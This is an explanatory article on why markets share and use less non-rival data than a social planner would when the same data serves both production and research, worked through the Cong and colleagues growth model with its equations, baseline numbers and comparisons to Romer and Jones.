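# Why markets use too little data when the same data serves production and innovation

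## What do non-rival data, a social planner and balanced growth mean?

Any number of people can use the same data at once without using it up, whether it is a map or a log of purchases. There is therefore much to gain from sharing data widely, but markets may supply and use less of it than would be best for society. The people who give up data and the firms that buy it weigh their own gains and losses, while part of the benefit goes to others, including the founders and customers of firms that do not exist yet. If researchers need the same data to invent new products, the shortage can also slow growth, though economists disagree about whether the slowdown is permanent or temporary.

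### Non-rivalry

A taxi driver who spends an hour taking one passenger to the airport can't spend that hour driving anyone else, but many people can use the record of that trip at the same time. New York has had such records for its yellow taxis since 2009. They include the time and place of pick-up and drop-off, the distance, the fare, the type of payment and the number of passengers, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Trip Record User Guide*. The city's taxi regulator uses them to trace belongings that passengers leave behind, according to NYC Analytics' *What Taxi Trip Data Tells Us About Mobility and Driver Welfare*. A taxi firm can use records like these to route its cars today, while someone else uses the same records to help design a new service. *Scaling Law of Urban Ride Sharing* applies an algorithm to more than 156 million taxi trips in New York, San Francisco,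 Singapore and Vienna to work out how many of the rides strangers could have shared. *Incentive-driven transition to high ride-sharing adoption* uses over 250 million ride requests from New York in 2019 to see where people actually choose a shared ride.

Economists call the driver's hour rival and the trip record non-rival. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, distinguished this property from excludability, the owner's ability to stop others from using something. Rivalry depends only on technology, whereas excludability also depends on the law. Trip records remain non-rival even if a firm encrypts them, because encryption blocks uses that would have caused no loss to the firm's own operations. The firm may still have reasons to encrypt them, for example if it fears that the data would help a competitor replace it.

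Data can be non-rival across firms, over time and across sectors. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, stress that many firms can use the same location histories, medical records or driving data simultaneously. To show how unusual this is, they imagine that machines had the same property, so that every car worker in the economy could use the whole industry's stock of equipment at once. Cong, Xie and Zhang (2021), in *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy*, add that data is non-rival over time, or "dynamically nonrival", because research turns this year's data into knowledge that people can use every year afterwards. Cong, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Endogenous Growth Under Multiple Uses of Data*, study non-rivalry across sectors with a growth model in which the same data serves both the firms that make today's goods and the researchers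 who invent new ones.

### Data, ideas and AI systems

Ideas are non-rival too, and economists had a theory of ideas long before they had one of data. Jones and Tonetti define information as anything that a string of ones and zeros can represent completely, and an idea as information that gives instructions for making something. Data is all other information, such as heart-rate histories, labelled photographs and trip records. Nobody can build a product by following a heart-rate history, but it may help in making a product or in finding a new idea.

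Their example is the self-driving car. The data consists of readings from cameras and other sensors, and records of what expert drivers did in each situation. Engineers use it to estimate the parameters of a program that predicts what an expert would do. The finished program is an idea because it is a set of instructions, which a maker can install in one car or a million. Veldkamp and Chung (2024), in *Data and the Aggregate Economy*, make the same distinction for artificial intelligence in general, which they treat as a technology powered by data but distinct from it.

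Engineers carry ideas with them when they change jobs, but they cannot memorize a large data set. Veldkamp and Chung therefore conclude that data leaks less than technology does. A firm can usually keep its data to itself if it wants to.

### Externalities and the planner

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision and neither pays nor receives anything for it. Suppose a trip record is worth 5 cents to the taxi firm and 7 cents to people who will gain from later inventions, while sharing it costs the passenger 8 cents in lost privacy. Sharing is worthwhile for society because the total benefit of 12 cents exceeds the 8-cent cost. But the firm will pay at most 5 cents and the future beneficiaries take no part in the deal, so the passenger keeps the record to herself. The externality is the 7 cents, which is the difference between the social and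 private value of sharing.

Economists measure the effect of such wedges on a whole economy by comparing the market outcome with what a social planner would choose. The planner is an imaginary decision-maker who chooses every allocation to maximise people's welfare, and is used as a benchmark rather than a proposal for running an economy. The planner has the same number of workers and the same technology as the market, and people dislike losing their privacy just as much. In the model of Cong and colleagues, the planner chooses how to divide workers between production and research, and how much data each person shares.

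The social planner's choice is compared with the market economy, which economists also call the decentralised equilibrium. In the market economy, consumers decide what to buy and how much data to sell, firms decide how many workers to hire and how much data to buy, and prices adjust until supply equals demand. A standard result in economics is that competitive markets for ordinary goods are efficient when there are no externalities, meaning that nobody could gain unless somebody else lost. That result depends on rivalry, as Jones (2019) points out in *Paul Romer*, and it fails when production needs a non-rival input.

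Romer explains the failure with the example of a firm that makes disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive. It can double its output by building a second factory and hiring a second set of workers, because both factories can use the same design. If it had also spent twice as long on the design and come up with a 30-megabyte drive, it would have doubled every input and tripled the amount of storage it produced. Economists call this increasing returns, which means that output rises by more than the inputs do.

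Increasing returns benefit society but create a problem for competitive markets. If competition pushed the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, the revenue would just cover the factory and the wages, leaving nothing for the engineers' 10,000 hours. A firm that foresaw this would never commission the design. So either someone must charge more than the cost of production, or the design must come about in a way that the market does not pay for. Either way, there is no general reason to expect the market outcome to match the planner's.

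### Growth through new products

Romer based a theory of economic growth on this observation, and most models of data and growth build on his theory. In it, growth comes from the invention of new products, or varieties. His varieties are machines that other firms rent, while those in the model of Cong and colleagues are consumer goods, but the mechanism is much the same.

Researchers produce designs, and each design makes one new variety possible. The patent's owner is the only seller of that variety and charges a markup over the cost of making one more unit. Firms compete for the patent and bid its price up to the value of all the profits it will bring, so the money goes to the researchers. In Romer's version the patent lasts forever. Jones and Tonetti make the monopoly temporary by letting new owners take over existing varieties at random moments, a form of creative destruction.

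The patent does not cover everything a design is good for. In Romer's illustration, nobody may make or sell a patented widget without the inventor's consent, but anybody may read the patent and learn something that helps to design a "wodget". The inventor of the widget receives nothing for this help, which is a knowledge spillover. Every existing variety thus makes the next one easier to invent. With N for the number of varieties, L_R for the number of researchers and ε for their productivity, the theory comes down to one line:

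new varieties per year = ε × L_R × N

Dividing by N gives the growth rate of varieties, ε × L_R. If that rate is 3 per cent, an economy with 1,000 varieties gains 30 in a year, and once it has 2,000, the same number of researchers adds 60 a year. A constant number of researchers can therefore keep the economy growing at a constant rate. Romer acknowledged that he had built this result in by assuming that research becomes more productive in exact proportion to N.

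Romer gave two reasons to expect too little research in such an economy. Inventors earn nothing from the help they give to later inventors. They also cannot capture all that their product is worth to its users, because they charge everyone the same monopoly price. In Romer's model, the patent holder's share of the extra output from a new machine equals the share of machines in the value of total output. If machines accounted for a third of that value, two thirds of the gain would go to other people. The planner counts both benefits, puts more people into research and obtains faster growth.

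The value of a new variety to the economy as a whole depends on how easily buyers can replace one variety with another, which the parameter γ measures. Cong and colleagues use a standard value, γ = 4, so when one product becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to the rest, its sales fall by about 4 per cent relative to theirs. They combine all varieties into a single measure of output. When all N varieties sell in the same quantity, total output equals N^(γ/(γ−1)) times the output of one variety, or N^(4/3) times when γ is 4.

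If N doubles while the number of production workers stays the same, each variety has half as many workers. Its output only halves, because every producer can still use all the data. The factor N^(4/3) rises to about 2.52 times its old value, so total output is about 2.52 / 2 = 1.26 times what it was, a rise of 26 per cent. In general, output is proportional to N^(1/(γ−1)), which here is N^(1/3), so doubling output takes eight times as many varieties. A new variety adds less when the products are more alike.

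### Balanced growth and its two explanations

Models of this kind are easiest to compare in the long run, after the effects of their starting conditions have faded. On a balanced growth path, every variable grows at a constant rate, which may be zero. For example, the number of varieties might grow by 3 per cent a year and output by about 1 per cent, in line with the exponent of one third, while the share of people in research and the amount of data per person stay constant.

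In fully endogenous growth models, the long-run growth rate depends on choices, such as how many people do research and how much data they have, even when the population is constant. A policy that moves workers into research permanently raises the growth rate. In semi-endogenous growth models, population growth and fixed features of technology or preferences set the long-run rate, so most choices affect only the level of output. The same policy speeds up growth for a while and leaves the economy richer than it would have been, but growth then returns to its old rate.

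If a shortage of data lowers an economy's growth rate, the loss keeps widening. Over 70 years, an economy that grows by 1 per cent a year doubles, while one that grows by 2 per cent quadruples. If the shortage lowers only the level of output, an economy that is 10 per cent poorer than it could be stays 10 per cent poorer.

Romer's equation is fully endogenous. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that it did not fit the record of the industrial countries and proposed the semi-endogenous alternative. The two differ on whether new ideas become harder to find as they accumulate. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, illustrates this with computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35 per cent a year for decades from 1971, but by the end of the period, keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort. In Romer's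 equation, 18 times the effort should have meant 18 times the growth rate. Jones reports the same pattern for crops, medicines and the American economy as a whole, which is strong evidence against taking the fully endogenous assumption literally.

The growth lost to bad choices still matters, because the adjustment can be very slow. Jones considers an economy whose stock of ideas is growing by 2 per cent a year and will eventually slow to 1 per cent. If ideas keep getting harder to find at the rate seen in the economy at large, growth falls halfway, to 1.5 per cent, in 14 years. At the rate for computer chips, this takes 203 years, which is so long that a "temporary" effect on growth is hard to tell from a permanent one.

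### Data as a by-product with a privacy cost

Unlike ideas, most business data takes no deliberate effort to produce. When a shop makes a sale, it learns what it sold, when, to whom and how the customer paid. Veldkamp and Chung conclude that nobody needs a special incentive to produce data, although storing and processing it costs money, whereas inventors need the prospect of a monopoly. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each unit of consumption generates one unit of data. In the model of Cong and colleagues, people also generate data by consuming. They decide how much of it to share, and cannot sell more than they generate.

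If data cost nothing to make or reuse, and sharing it hurt no one, the planner would simply share all of it. The models therefore include a privacy cost. For Cong and colleagues, this covers losses from leaks and hacking, firms using what they know about customers to charge them more, and discomfort at being watched. Jones and Tonetti's version covers people's various objections to sharing data with firms, without modelling each one separately.

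In the formula of Cong and colleagues, a person who consumes c and shares an amount d of data has welfare ln c − κd²/2 at each moment, where κ sets how much the loss of privacy hurts. Because d is squared, sharing twice as much hurts four times as much. With κ = 0.2, a value the authors chose for illustration, sharing one unit is as bad as losing about 10 per cent of one's consumption, and sharing two units is as bad as losing about a third. Because the harm grows this way, both the person and a planner who cares about her will limit how much data she shares.

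Some data does take work to produce. Jones and Tonetti contrast Tesla, which gathers data while its customers drive, with Waymo, which set up artificial towns and drove test cars around them. *No Last Mile* (2026) models an economy in which people are paid to produce data for AI systems. This work uses labour that could produce other goods, and the model predicts that more labour will go into it where each unit raises productivity more. Paying for the work does not remove the externality. Other firms that build on the same AI model also gain from the know-how it creates, so the company that pays for it may still invest too little.

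## How much data would a planner use when it serves both production and research?

In the long run, a planner would have each person share a constant amount of data, almost entirely for research. Cong and colleagues derive this result in the August 2021 draft of their paper, which was published in the *Journal of Economic Dynamics and Control* in 2022. Output keeps growing in their model even though the amount of data does not, because researchers turn each year's data into knowledge that stays useful.

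### Consumers, firms and researchers

The population, L, is constant. Each person's welfare at any moment is again ln c − κd²/2. She discounts future welfare at a rate ρ, 3 per cent a year in the baseline. Because of the logarithm, 1 per cent more consumption adds the same welfare whether she is rich or poor.

The model holds population, L, constant, so long-run growth has to come from how people use data and labour rather than from having more people. Under semi-endogenous growth, an economy whose population stops growing eventually stops growing too, which the authors consider contrary to the facts.

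Data lasts only for the moment people generate it, so firms and researchers constantly need new data. Li, Wang and Yang also assume that data loses all its value immediately in their later model, *Data-Driven Innovation and Growth* (2024), which has the same welfare formula. This assumption means they don't have to track a stock of old data. The more a person consumes, the more data she can share at any time.

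A firm's output equals the number of its workers times D^η, where D = L × d is everyone's data combined. The weight of data in production, η, is 0.1 in the baseline, so doubling the data raises a firm's output by about 7 per cent. Doubling both data and workers would multiply its output by 2.14, so production has increasing returns.

Every firm uses the whole of D. In an economy with 1,000 firms, each has on average a thousandth of the production workers but all of the data. If the firms had to divide the data as they divide the workers, output would be only half as large, because 1,000^0.1 is about 2. Adding up the varieties in the usual way gives total output, Y:

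Y = N^(1/(γ−1)) × L_E × D^η

L_E is the number of production workers. The first factor is the gain from variety. Since D is the sum of everyone's data, a larger population also makes each person richer. If the population doubled and each person still shared the same amount of data, every worker would have twice as much data to work with, and output per person would be 7 per cent higher.

Researchers invent new varieties with labour and the same data:

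Ṅ = ε × N × L_R^(1−ξ) × D^ξ

Ṅ is the change in N per year, which is the number of new varieties. Existing varieties help researchers as they do in Romer's equation, which is the special case ξ = 0. In the baseline, ξ is 0.5, so doubling either the researchers or the data alone gives 41 per cent more new varieties, and doubling both gives twice as many.

Data plays a somewhat different role in production and research. A higher η makes production workers more productive without reducing the weight of labour, whereas a higher ξ shifts weight from researchers to data. The paper compares this second effect to automation. Its main findings also hold in a version of the model where data takes weight from labour in production too.

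Each person does one unit of work, in production or in research. If l_R is the share of people in research, the share in production is l_E = 1 − l_R.

### Weighing privacy against production and research

Suppose the planner asks everyone to share 1 per cent more data. Each person's welfare loss from sharing data, κd²/2, rises by about 2 per cent because d is squared, which is an extra loss of 0.01 × κd². Output rises by η per cent, which adds 0.01 × η to the logarithm of consumption. Researchers also invent ξ per cent more varieties, which adds 0.01 × ξλṄ to welfare, where λ is the welfare that society gains from one more variety.

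The planner keeps asking for more data until the loss equals the sum of the two gains:

κd² = η + ξλṄ

Dividing both sides by d gives the same rule for one extra unit of data. The marginal privacy cost, κd, equals the marginal gain in production, η/d, plus the marginal gain in research, ξλṄ/d.

The two gains add up because data is non-rival. Labour is rival, so the planner moves people between the sectors until an extra person is equally valuable in each. Moving a small share of the population out of production costs 1/l_E in welfare for each unit moved, and putting them into research gains (1−ξ)λṄ/l_R. Setting these equal gives the rule for labour:

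l_R / l_E = (1−ξ)λṄ

Both rules contain λṄ, the social value of a year's inventions.

### The social value of varieties

If the economy had 1 per cent more varieties, its output would be a third of 1 per cent higher with γ = 4. This lead would last, because research adds varieties in proportion to those that already exist. An economy that starts 1 per cent ahead and has the same researchers and data will still be 1 per cent ahead in fifty years. The gain in welfare is the same every year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a constant yearly gain is worth about 33 times one year's gain, so the extra varieties are worth roughly 11 per cent of one year's consumption.

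In symbols, the total value of all varieties is

λN = 1 / ((γ−1)ρ)

which is 11.1 in the baseline. It is smaller if people are more impatient or if the products are more alike.

Cong and colleagues derive this from an equation for how λ changes over time:

ρλ − λ̇ = 1/((γ−1)N) + λg

Here g is the growth rate of varieties, Ṅ/N. On the right, the first term is what one more variety adds to current welfare through higher output, and the second, the knowledge spillover, is what it adds by helping researchers. On a balanced growth path, λ falls at the rate g because each variety matters less as their number grows. So −λ̇ and λg are equal and cancel, and multiplying what remains by N gives the formula.

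A single new variety becomes less valuable over time, but researchers invent more of them every year. The two changes offset each other exactly, so a year's inventions are always worth λṄ = g/((γ−1)ρ).

### Two equations for data and growth

Putting this value into the rule for data gives the first of two equations that determine the planner's choice:

g = (γ−1)ρ(κd² − η) / ξ

It shows how fast varieties must grow for sharing an amount d of data to be worthwhile. Each extra unit shared hurts people more than the last, so sharing more is worthwhile only if varieties grow faster.

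The other equation shows how fast varieties can grow with that amount of data. It is the research equation divided by N:

g = εL × l_R^(1−ξ) × d^ξ

The share of researchers follows from the two rules, which together give l_R/(1−l_R) = ((1−ξ)/ξ)(κd² − η).

The baseline values are η = 0.1, ξ = 0.5, κ = 0.2, γ = 4, ρ = 0.03, L = 1 and ε = 1. With these values, people need growth of 0.18 × (0.2d² − 0.1), and researchers can deliver growth equal to the square root of l_R × d.

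If each person shared 5 units of data, growth of 0.88 would be enough to justify the sharing. Researchers could deliver 2.04, so the planner would choose more data. Sharing 12 units would require growth of 5.17, but researchers could deliver only 3.41, so the planner would choose less. Required and achievable growth are equal at d = 9.03, where g is 2.916 and 94.2 per cent of people do research. Output grows at a third of that rate, 0.972. These are annual rates, so output would grow far faster than in any real economy, because the values of κ and ξ are only illustrative.

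The equations also have a solution at d = 0.707, with no researchers and no growth. The planner rejects it because the first few researchers with data to work on are extremely productive.

The planner wants so much data because of research, which provides more than 99 per cent of the benefit from an extra unit of data at the baseline values. The left side of the rule for data, κd², is 16.3. On the right side, production contributes 0.1 and research 16.2.

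Changing the parameters confirms this. If η were 0.5, five times its baseline value, growth would rise only from 2.92 to 2.94. If ξ were 0.25, half its baseline value, people would share 4.40 units instead of 9.03, and growth would drop to 1.36. A stronger dislike of sharing also slows growth. If κ were 1, the planner would choose 3.05 units and growth would be 1.66.

Growth also depends heavily on population size. With L = 2, the planner's growth rate would be about 7.5, more than twice the baseline, because twice as many people would do research and supply data. This dependence, called a scale effect, is a common weakness of fully endogenous models, since larger countries do not grow faster in proportion to their population.

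### Why data levels off while output keeps growing

If d kept rising, the privacy cost would grow with the square of d, while the gains would grow much more slowly. In production, 1 per cent more data always adds η per cent to output, so this part of the benefit stays at 0.1 however much data there is. In research, the number of new varieties grows less than in proportion to the data. Eventually, another unit of data would add more to the privacy cost than to the gains, and the planner stops there.

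A constant flow of data is nevertheless enough for constant growth. On the balanced growth path, total output is

Y = N^(1/(γ−1)) × (1 − l_R) × d^η × L^(1+η)

and only N changes. Using data in production raises output once, by the factor d^η, but output can't keep growing this way unless people share ever more data. In research, the same flow of data adds a constant percentage to N every year.

The level of d also stays constant because the welfare formula uses the logarithm of consumption. As people get richer, 1 per cent more consumption is still worth as much to them, so they remain willing to give up the same amount of privacy for it. In *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy*, by contrast, extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer, and each person shares less and less data in the long run. Under that paper's formula, the decline is zero when utility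 is logarithmic.

Jones and Tonetti get a different pattern because they measure the harm from lost privacy differently. In their model, people care about the proportion of their data they share, not the amount. Consumers who share half of their data suffer the same harm when they generate ten times as much, so the total amount of data can keep growing without increasing that harm.

### Turning data into knowledge

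Suppose a taxi firm uses last year's trip records to work out a better rule for assigning cars to passengers. The passengers gave up some privacy when they shared the records. The firm can follow the rule for decades, and other firms can improve on it, without anyone looking at the trips again. If the firm instead used trip records to predict where passengers will be each night, it would need new records every day, and passengers would give up more privacy each time.

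Cong and colleagues say that innovation "desensitizes" data, because the knowledge it produces, such as blueprints, algorithm code and general economic patterns, does not reveal private information. In their model, data that researchers use today therefore harms privacy only today, while the resulting varieties raise output forever. This is the main reason they find data so much more valuable in research than in production.

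However, knowledge can retain private details of the data it came from. *How much do language models memorize? (2025)* distinguishes what a language model contains about its particular training data, which the paper calls unintended memorization, from what it contains about the general process that produced the data. Only the second is knowledge in Cong and colleagues' sense. Experiments with hundreds of models showed that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 450 megabytes of memorized data.

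The same experiments suggest that the problem shrinks as the data set grows. The models memorized their training data until they reached capacity, then memorized less as they began to learn general patterns. So the assumption that knowledge is harmless seems more reasonable for a small model trained on a lot of data than for a large model trained on a few personal records. If a model retains private details, its continued use could cause new privacy losses, which the planner's calculation leaves out.

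### The early phase

A poor economy may not generate as much data as the planner would like to use. In the baseline, when each person generates less than 0.707 units, the gain in production alone justifies sharing all of it. Above that level, the planner still shares everything because it helps research, until the supply exceeds the long-run amount.

During this phase, data contributes to growth in both sectors. People consume more as output rises, which generates more data, and the additional data raises output further. The growth rate of output is then the sum of three parts:

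growth of output = g/(γ−1) + growth of l_E + η × growth of d

If data per person grew by 10 per cent a year, its use in production would add 1 percentage point to output growth. Once data per person reaches its long-run level, this contribution disappears, as does any effect of people moving between sectors, and all growth comes from new varieties.

The early phase may last a long time. *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* describes a growth trap in which a slow start leaves an economy with little data, and the lack of data delays faster growth. Even a planner cannot escape the trap just by choosing differently, because people cannot share data they have not generated.

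### Using data for only one purpose

To find out what each use contributes, Cong and colleagues also work out what the planner would do if only one sector could use data.

| Where the planner can use data | Data per person, d | Growth of varieties, g | Share of people in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and research | 9.03 | 2.916 | 94.2% |
| Production only | 0.707 | 0.910 | 91.0% |
| Research only | 8.99 | 2.910 | 94.2% |

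When only production can use data, the rule for data simplifies to κd² = η, so d is the square root of η/κ. Varieties grow at the rate εL − (γ−1)ρ, or 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. This rate doesn't depend on κ or η. If people shared half as much data, output would be about 7 per cent lower at every date but would grow just as fast, because data sharing affects long-run growth only if researchers use the data.

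The difference between 0.910 and 2.916 reflects more than the effect of data on research, though. Setting ξ to zero takes data out of research, but it also doubles the weight of labour, from 0.5 to 1. If researchers could use data but people shared only 0.707 units each, growth would be about 0.76, which is slower than with no data in research. The size of the difference therefore depends on the units used to measure data and research productivity. The comparison with research-only use avoids this problem because the research equation stays the same.

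Using the same data in both sectors helps both, but it helps production much more. With production alone, people would share 0.707 units of data each. Adding research raises this to 9.03 units, and production firms can use all of it, so each production worker makes 29 per cent more for the same number of varieties. With research alone, people would share 8.99 units. The gain in production justifies a slightly greater loss of privacy, so they share 9.03 units instead, and researchers use the extra data to raise growth from 2.910 to 2.916.

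### When further uses add to the privacy cost

So far, the privacy cost has depended only on how much data people share, not on how many others use it. This is a strong assumption, because each additional user may leak the data or be hacked. Cong and colleagues relax it in two ways.

In one version, using the data in both sectors multiplies the privacy cost by 1 + α. Even a very small α cancels the boost that production gives to growth, because the gain in production is so small compared with the privacy cost. The break-even α is η/(κd²), or about 0.006. With α = 0.006, growth is still just above the 2.910 of research-only use, but with α = 0.008 it is 2.908.

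The authors conclude that the planner should limit the use of data in production when the additional harm to privacy is large. Slower growth alone is not enough reason to limit it, because production firms also produce about 25 per cent more with the same workers and varieties when they have 9 units of data per person. In the baseline, this gain outweighs the added harm to privacy until α reaches nearly 3 per cent. When α is between roughly 0.6 and 3 per cent, people are better off sharing data with production firms even though the economy grows a little more slowly.

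In the other version, each firm that uses people's data harms their privacy separately, so the total harm is N × κd²/2. As the number of firms, N, grows, the planner has to reduce d, the amount of data each person shares. If the division of labour stays constant, d halves whenever N quadruples. This slows research, and with ξ = 0.5, growth halves each time N increases sixteenfold and approaches zero in the long run. Sustained growth in the main model therefore requires that another firm can use the same data without adding to the harm or leaving less data for others.

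Some data can be used without reducing anyone's privacy. In *A Generalized Model of Growth in the Data Economy*, Xie and Zhang add two such kinds to the data that consumers generate: data from production, such as factory sensor readings, and data from nature, such as weather and geological records. Both take labour to collect and clean. Their model is semi-endogenous, with a growing population. If the new kinds can easily replace consumer data, long-run growth is faster than with consumer data alone. Otherwise, output is higher but long-run growth is the same, because research still depends on data that people are reluctant to share.

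## Why does the market supply less data in the same economy?

In the market version, people share 0.88 units of data each, compared with 9.03 under the planner. Varieties grow at a rate of 0.29 instead of 2.92, and 9.6 per cent of people do research instead of 94.2 per cent. Cong and colleagues give both versions the same technology and preferences, so the difference comes entirely from prices. Innovators pay for data according to what a new product will earn for its owner. In the baseline, those earnings are only about 5 per cent of what the product is worth to society.

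### The consumer's choice

Consumers sell their data to a data intermediary, a firm that buys data from everyone and sells the combined data set to many users. Each consumer takes the price as given and keeps selling until a little more income is no longer worth the loss of privacy.

If she shares 1 per cent more data, her privacy loss grows by 0.01 × κd², as it does for the planner. Her data income also grows by 1 per cent. Because her welfare depends on the logarithm of consumption, what matters is how large that income is relative to everything she consumes. She therefore shares data up to the point where

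κd² = data income / consumption

In the baseline, her data income equals 15.4 per cent of her consumption. Setting 0.2 × d² equal to 0.154 gives d = 0.878. To persuade her to share twice as much data, the intermediary would have to quadruple her data income, because the harm grows with the square of d.

### The intermediary and its prices

The intermediary sells the same data set to all the production firms and to the innovators. It charges each buyer a separate price, equal to what one more unit of data is worth to that buyer. In an economy with 1,000 production firms, the innovators as a group pay about 1,060 times as much as any single production firm. With separate prices, every buyer takes the whole data set. If production firms had to pay the innovators' price, they would buy only a small fraction of the data, even though letting them use the rest would cost nothing.

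New intermediaries can enter freely, and Cong and colleagues assume that this competition drives profits to zero. All the revenue then goes to consumers:

data income = payments from production firms + payments from innovators

Adding up the payments is right for a non-rival good because its value to society is the sum of its values to all its users. The economist Paul Samuelson showed in the 1950s that the amount of such a good is efficient when the users' combined benefit from a little more of it equals the cost of providing that extra amount. The planner's rule for data is an example of this condition, with lost privacy as the cost.

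The trip record in the earlier example was worth 5 cents in production and 7 cents through later inventions, and sharing it cost the passenger 8 cents in lost privacy. If each buyer paid the full value of its own use, the intermediary could offer the passenger 12 cents, and she would accept.

The shortage arises in this model because production firms pay less than η as a share of output and innovators pay less than ξλṄ. If both paid these amounts, the consumer's rule would become κd² = η + ξλṄ, which is the planner's rule, so non-rivalry alone does not cause the shortage. Jones and Tonetti, whose intermediary Cong and colleagues adopt, likewise find that an economy in which consumers own their data can come close to the best outcome.

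### What production firms pay

A production firm is the only seller of its variety, so it has to cut its price to sell more. With γ = 4, selling 1 per cent more requires a price cut of about a quarter of 1 per cent, so revenue rises by only 0.75 per cent. The firm will not pay more than this extra revenue for data that raises its output by 1 per cent.

Production firms therefore spend (1−1/γ)η of their revenue on data, which is 7.5 per cent in the baseline. The planner would value this use at η of revenue, or 10 per cent. The passenger in the example would receive 3.75 cents instead of 5 for the use of her record in production.

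The loss is small, and the price that innovators pay matters far more. If production firms paid the full 10 per cent and everything else worked as before, people would share 0.95 units of data instead of 0.88, and growth would rise from 0.29 to 0.30.

### What innovators earn from a new product

An innovator sells the patent for a new product variety to a firm, which will pay as much as it expects to earn in profit. That profit is smaller than the product's benefit to society, even before counting any help to later research.

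Suppose a new firm sells $100 worth of its product a year. With γ = 4, having the product available adds $133 to the value of total output. The workers who make it would have produced $100 worth of other goods, so the net gain to society is $33. The firm keeps less than this:

| | For society | For the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the product | $133 | $100 |
| Cost of workers | −$100 | −$75 |
| Cost of data | $0 | −$7.50 |
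| Net gain | $33 | $17.50 |

The firm pays its workers only $75 because every firm's markup holds wages below the value of what workers produce. It also pays $7.50 for data. This payment encourages consumers to share their data, but it makes starting a new firm less profitable. It doesn't reflect any cost to society, because data is non-rival and the firm's use leaves no less for anyone else. Without the data payment, the firm would keep $25 of the $33.

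Profit as a share of sales is

Γ = 1 − (1−1/γ)(1+η)

which is 0.175 in the baseline. The net gain to society is 1/(γ−1) of sales, or 0.333, so the firm captures 52.5 per cent of it. The result is similar in the version of the model where data takes weight from labour in production. There, the firm captures 58 per cent when data has a weight of 0.1.

### How new products reduce the value of old ones

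A patent owner must also consider how long the profit will last. In this model, patents never expire and no firm closes, but each new variety takes some sales from the existing ones. In the baseline market, total output grows by 9.7 per cent a year while the number of firms grows by 29 per cent, so sales per firm shrink by about 19 per cent a year.

Investors also discount future profit at the interest rate of 12.7 per cent, the sum of people's impatience (3 per cent) and consumption growth (9.7 per cent). Adding the 19.3 per cent decline in sales gives 32 per cent, so a new firm is worth only about three years of its current profit. If its sales kept pace with total output, it would be worth 33 years of profit.

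The growth of output raises both the interest rate and the firm's sales, so it cancels out. What remains is impatience plus the growth of varieties, ρ + g. The value of all firms together, relative to a year's output, is

private value = Γ / (ρ + g)

which is 0.175 / 0.32, or about 0.55. The corresponding social value of all varieties is 1/((γ−1)ρ), or 11.1. The growth rate g appears in the first formula but not in the second. To see why, it helps to write out what the owners and the planner count each year:

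(ρ + g) × private value = Γ

(ρ + g) × social value = 1/(γ−1) + g × social value

The g on the left of both equations reflects how each variety's value is diluted as others arrive. For the planner, the knowledge spillover in the last term exactly offsets this dilution, so g drops out. A patent owner bears the dilution but receives nothing from the later innovators whom the invention helped.

Dividing one value by the other gives

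private value / social value = (γ−1)Γ × ρ/(ρ+g)

The first factor is 0.525, the share of the immediate benefit that the firm captures. The second is 0.03/0.32, or 0.094, and reflects the missing payment for knowledge spillovers. Their product is 0.049, so an innovator receives about 5 per cent of what a new product is worth to society. In the trip record example, innovators would pay about a third of a cent for a use worth 7 cents. Adding the 3.75 cents from production, the passenger would get about 4 cents, so she would keep the record to herself.

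The 5 per cent figure depends on growth much faster than in any real economy. If varieties grew by 6 per cent a year, which would mean output growth of 2 per cent, the same formula would give 17.5 per cent. The figure also depends on Romer's assumption that research becomes more productive in exact proportion to the number of existing varieties. Jones's evidence that ideas get harder to find suggests that spillovers are weaker, so innovators may capture a larger share of the social value.

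The direction of the gap depends less on the details. Li and colleagues find that a planner's economy grows faster than a market economy in a model where data also helps improve product quality. They attribute the difference to the same two market failures, monopoly and externalities.

### Solving for the market outcome

Innovators spend a share ξ of the value of their patents on data. Adding this to what production firms pay gives the market's rule for data:

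κd² = (1−1/γ)η + ξ × Γg/(ρ+g)

Solving for g shows how fast varieties must grow for consumers to be willing to share an amount d:

g = ρ(κd² − (1−1/γ)η) / (ξΓ − [κd² − (1−1/γ)η])

The research equation again shows how fast varieties can grow with that much data, although the market now determines the share of researchers.

If each person shared 0.85 units, growth of 0.12 would justify the sharing, and researchers could deliver 0.27. Innovators would then offer more for data, and people would share more. Sharing 0.89 units would require growth of 0.61, but researchers could deliver only 0.30. Required and achievable growth are equal when each person shares d = 0.878 units, where growth g is 0.290 and 9.6 per cent of people do research. Cong and colleagues report these values.

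The effect of everyone sharing 1 per cent more data for a year, starting from the market outcome, shows how large the shortage is. The figures are percentages of a year's consumption.

| Use of the extra data | Payment to consumers | Benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| Research | 0.079 | 1.61 |
| Total | 0.154 | 1.71 |

The extra payment for sharing more data and the extra loss of privacy are both 0.154, so consumers have no reason to share more. But the extra benefit to society is 11 times as large as the loss of privacy. Research accounts for 98 per cent of the difference between that benefit and the payment.

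These figures conflict with part of the explanation in Cong and colleagues' introduction, which is that consumers share too little because they are "only paid by incumbent firms" and so are not fully compensated for helping to create future firms. In their equations, innovators also pay for data, and they provide slightly more than half of consumers' data income. The missing payment is from later innovators to earlier ones. If today's innovators could charge for the help they give to future research, they would earn more from each invention and pay more for data. Consumers would then supply more data because of the higher price, without needing to know about spillovers.

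The authors also call the arrival of new firms creative destruction. No firm in the model is replaced, but new firms dilute the sales of existing ones, which has a similar effect on the value of a patent.

### Why faster growth does not bring in much more data

More productive research should allow innovators to pay more for data, but this corrects the market only up to a point, because the money the market pays for research comes out of firms' profits.

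Of every $100 that consumers spend in the baseline market, $75 goes to production workers and $7.50 to consumers for the data used in production. The remaining $17.50 is profit. The owners of firms spend $15.86 of it on new patents, split equally between researchers and data, and keep $1.64. If growth were faster, they would spend more of the profit on new patents, but at most all of it.

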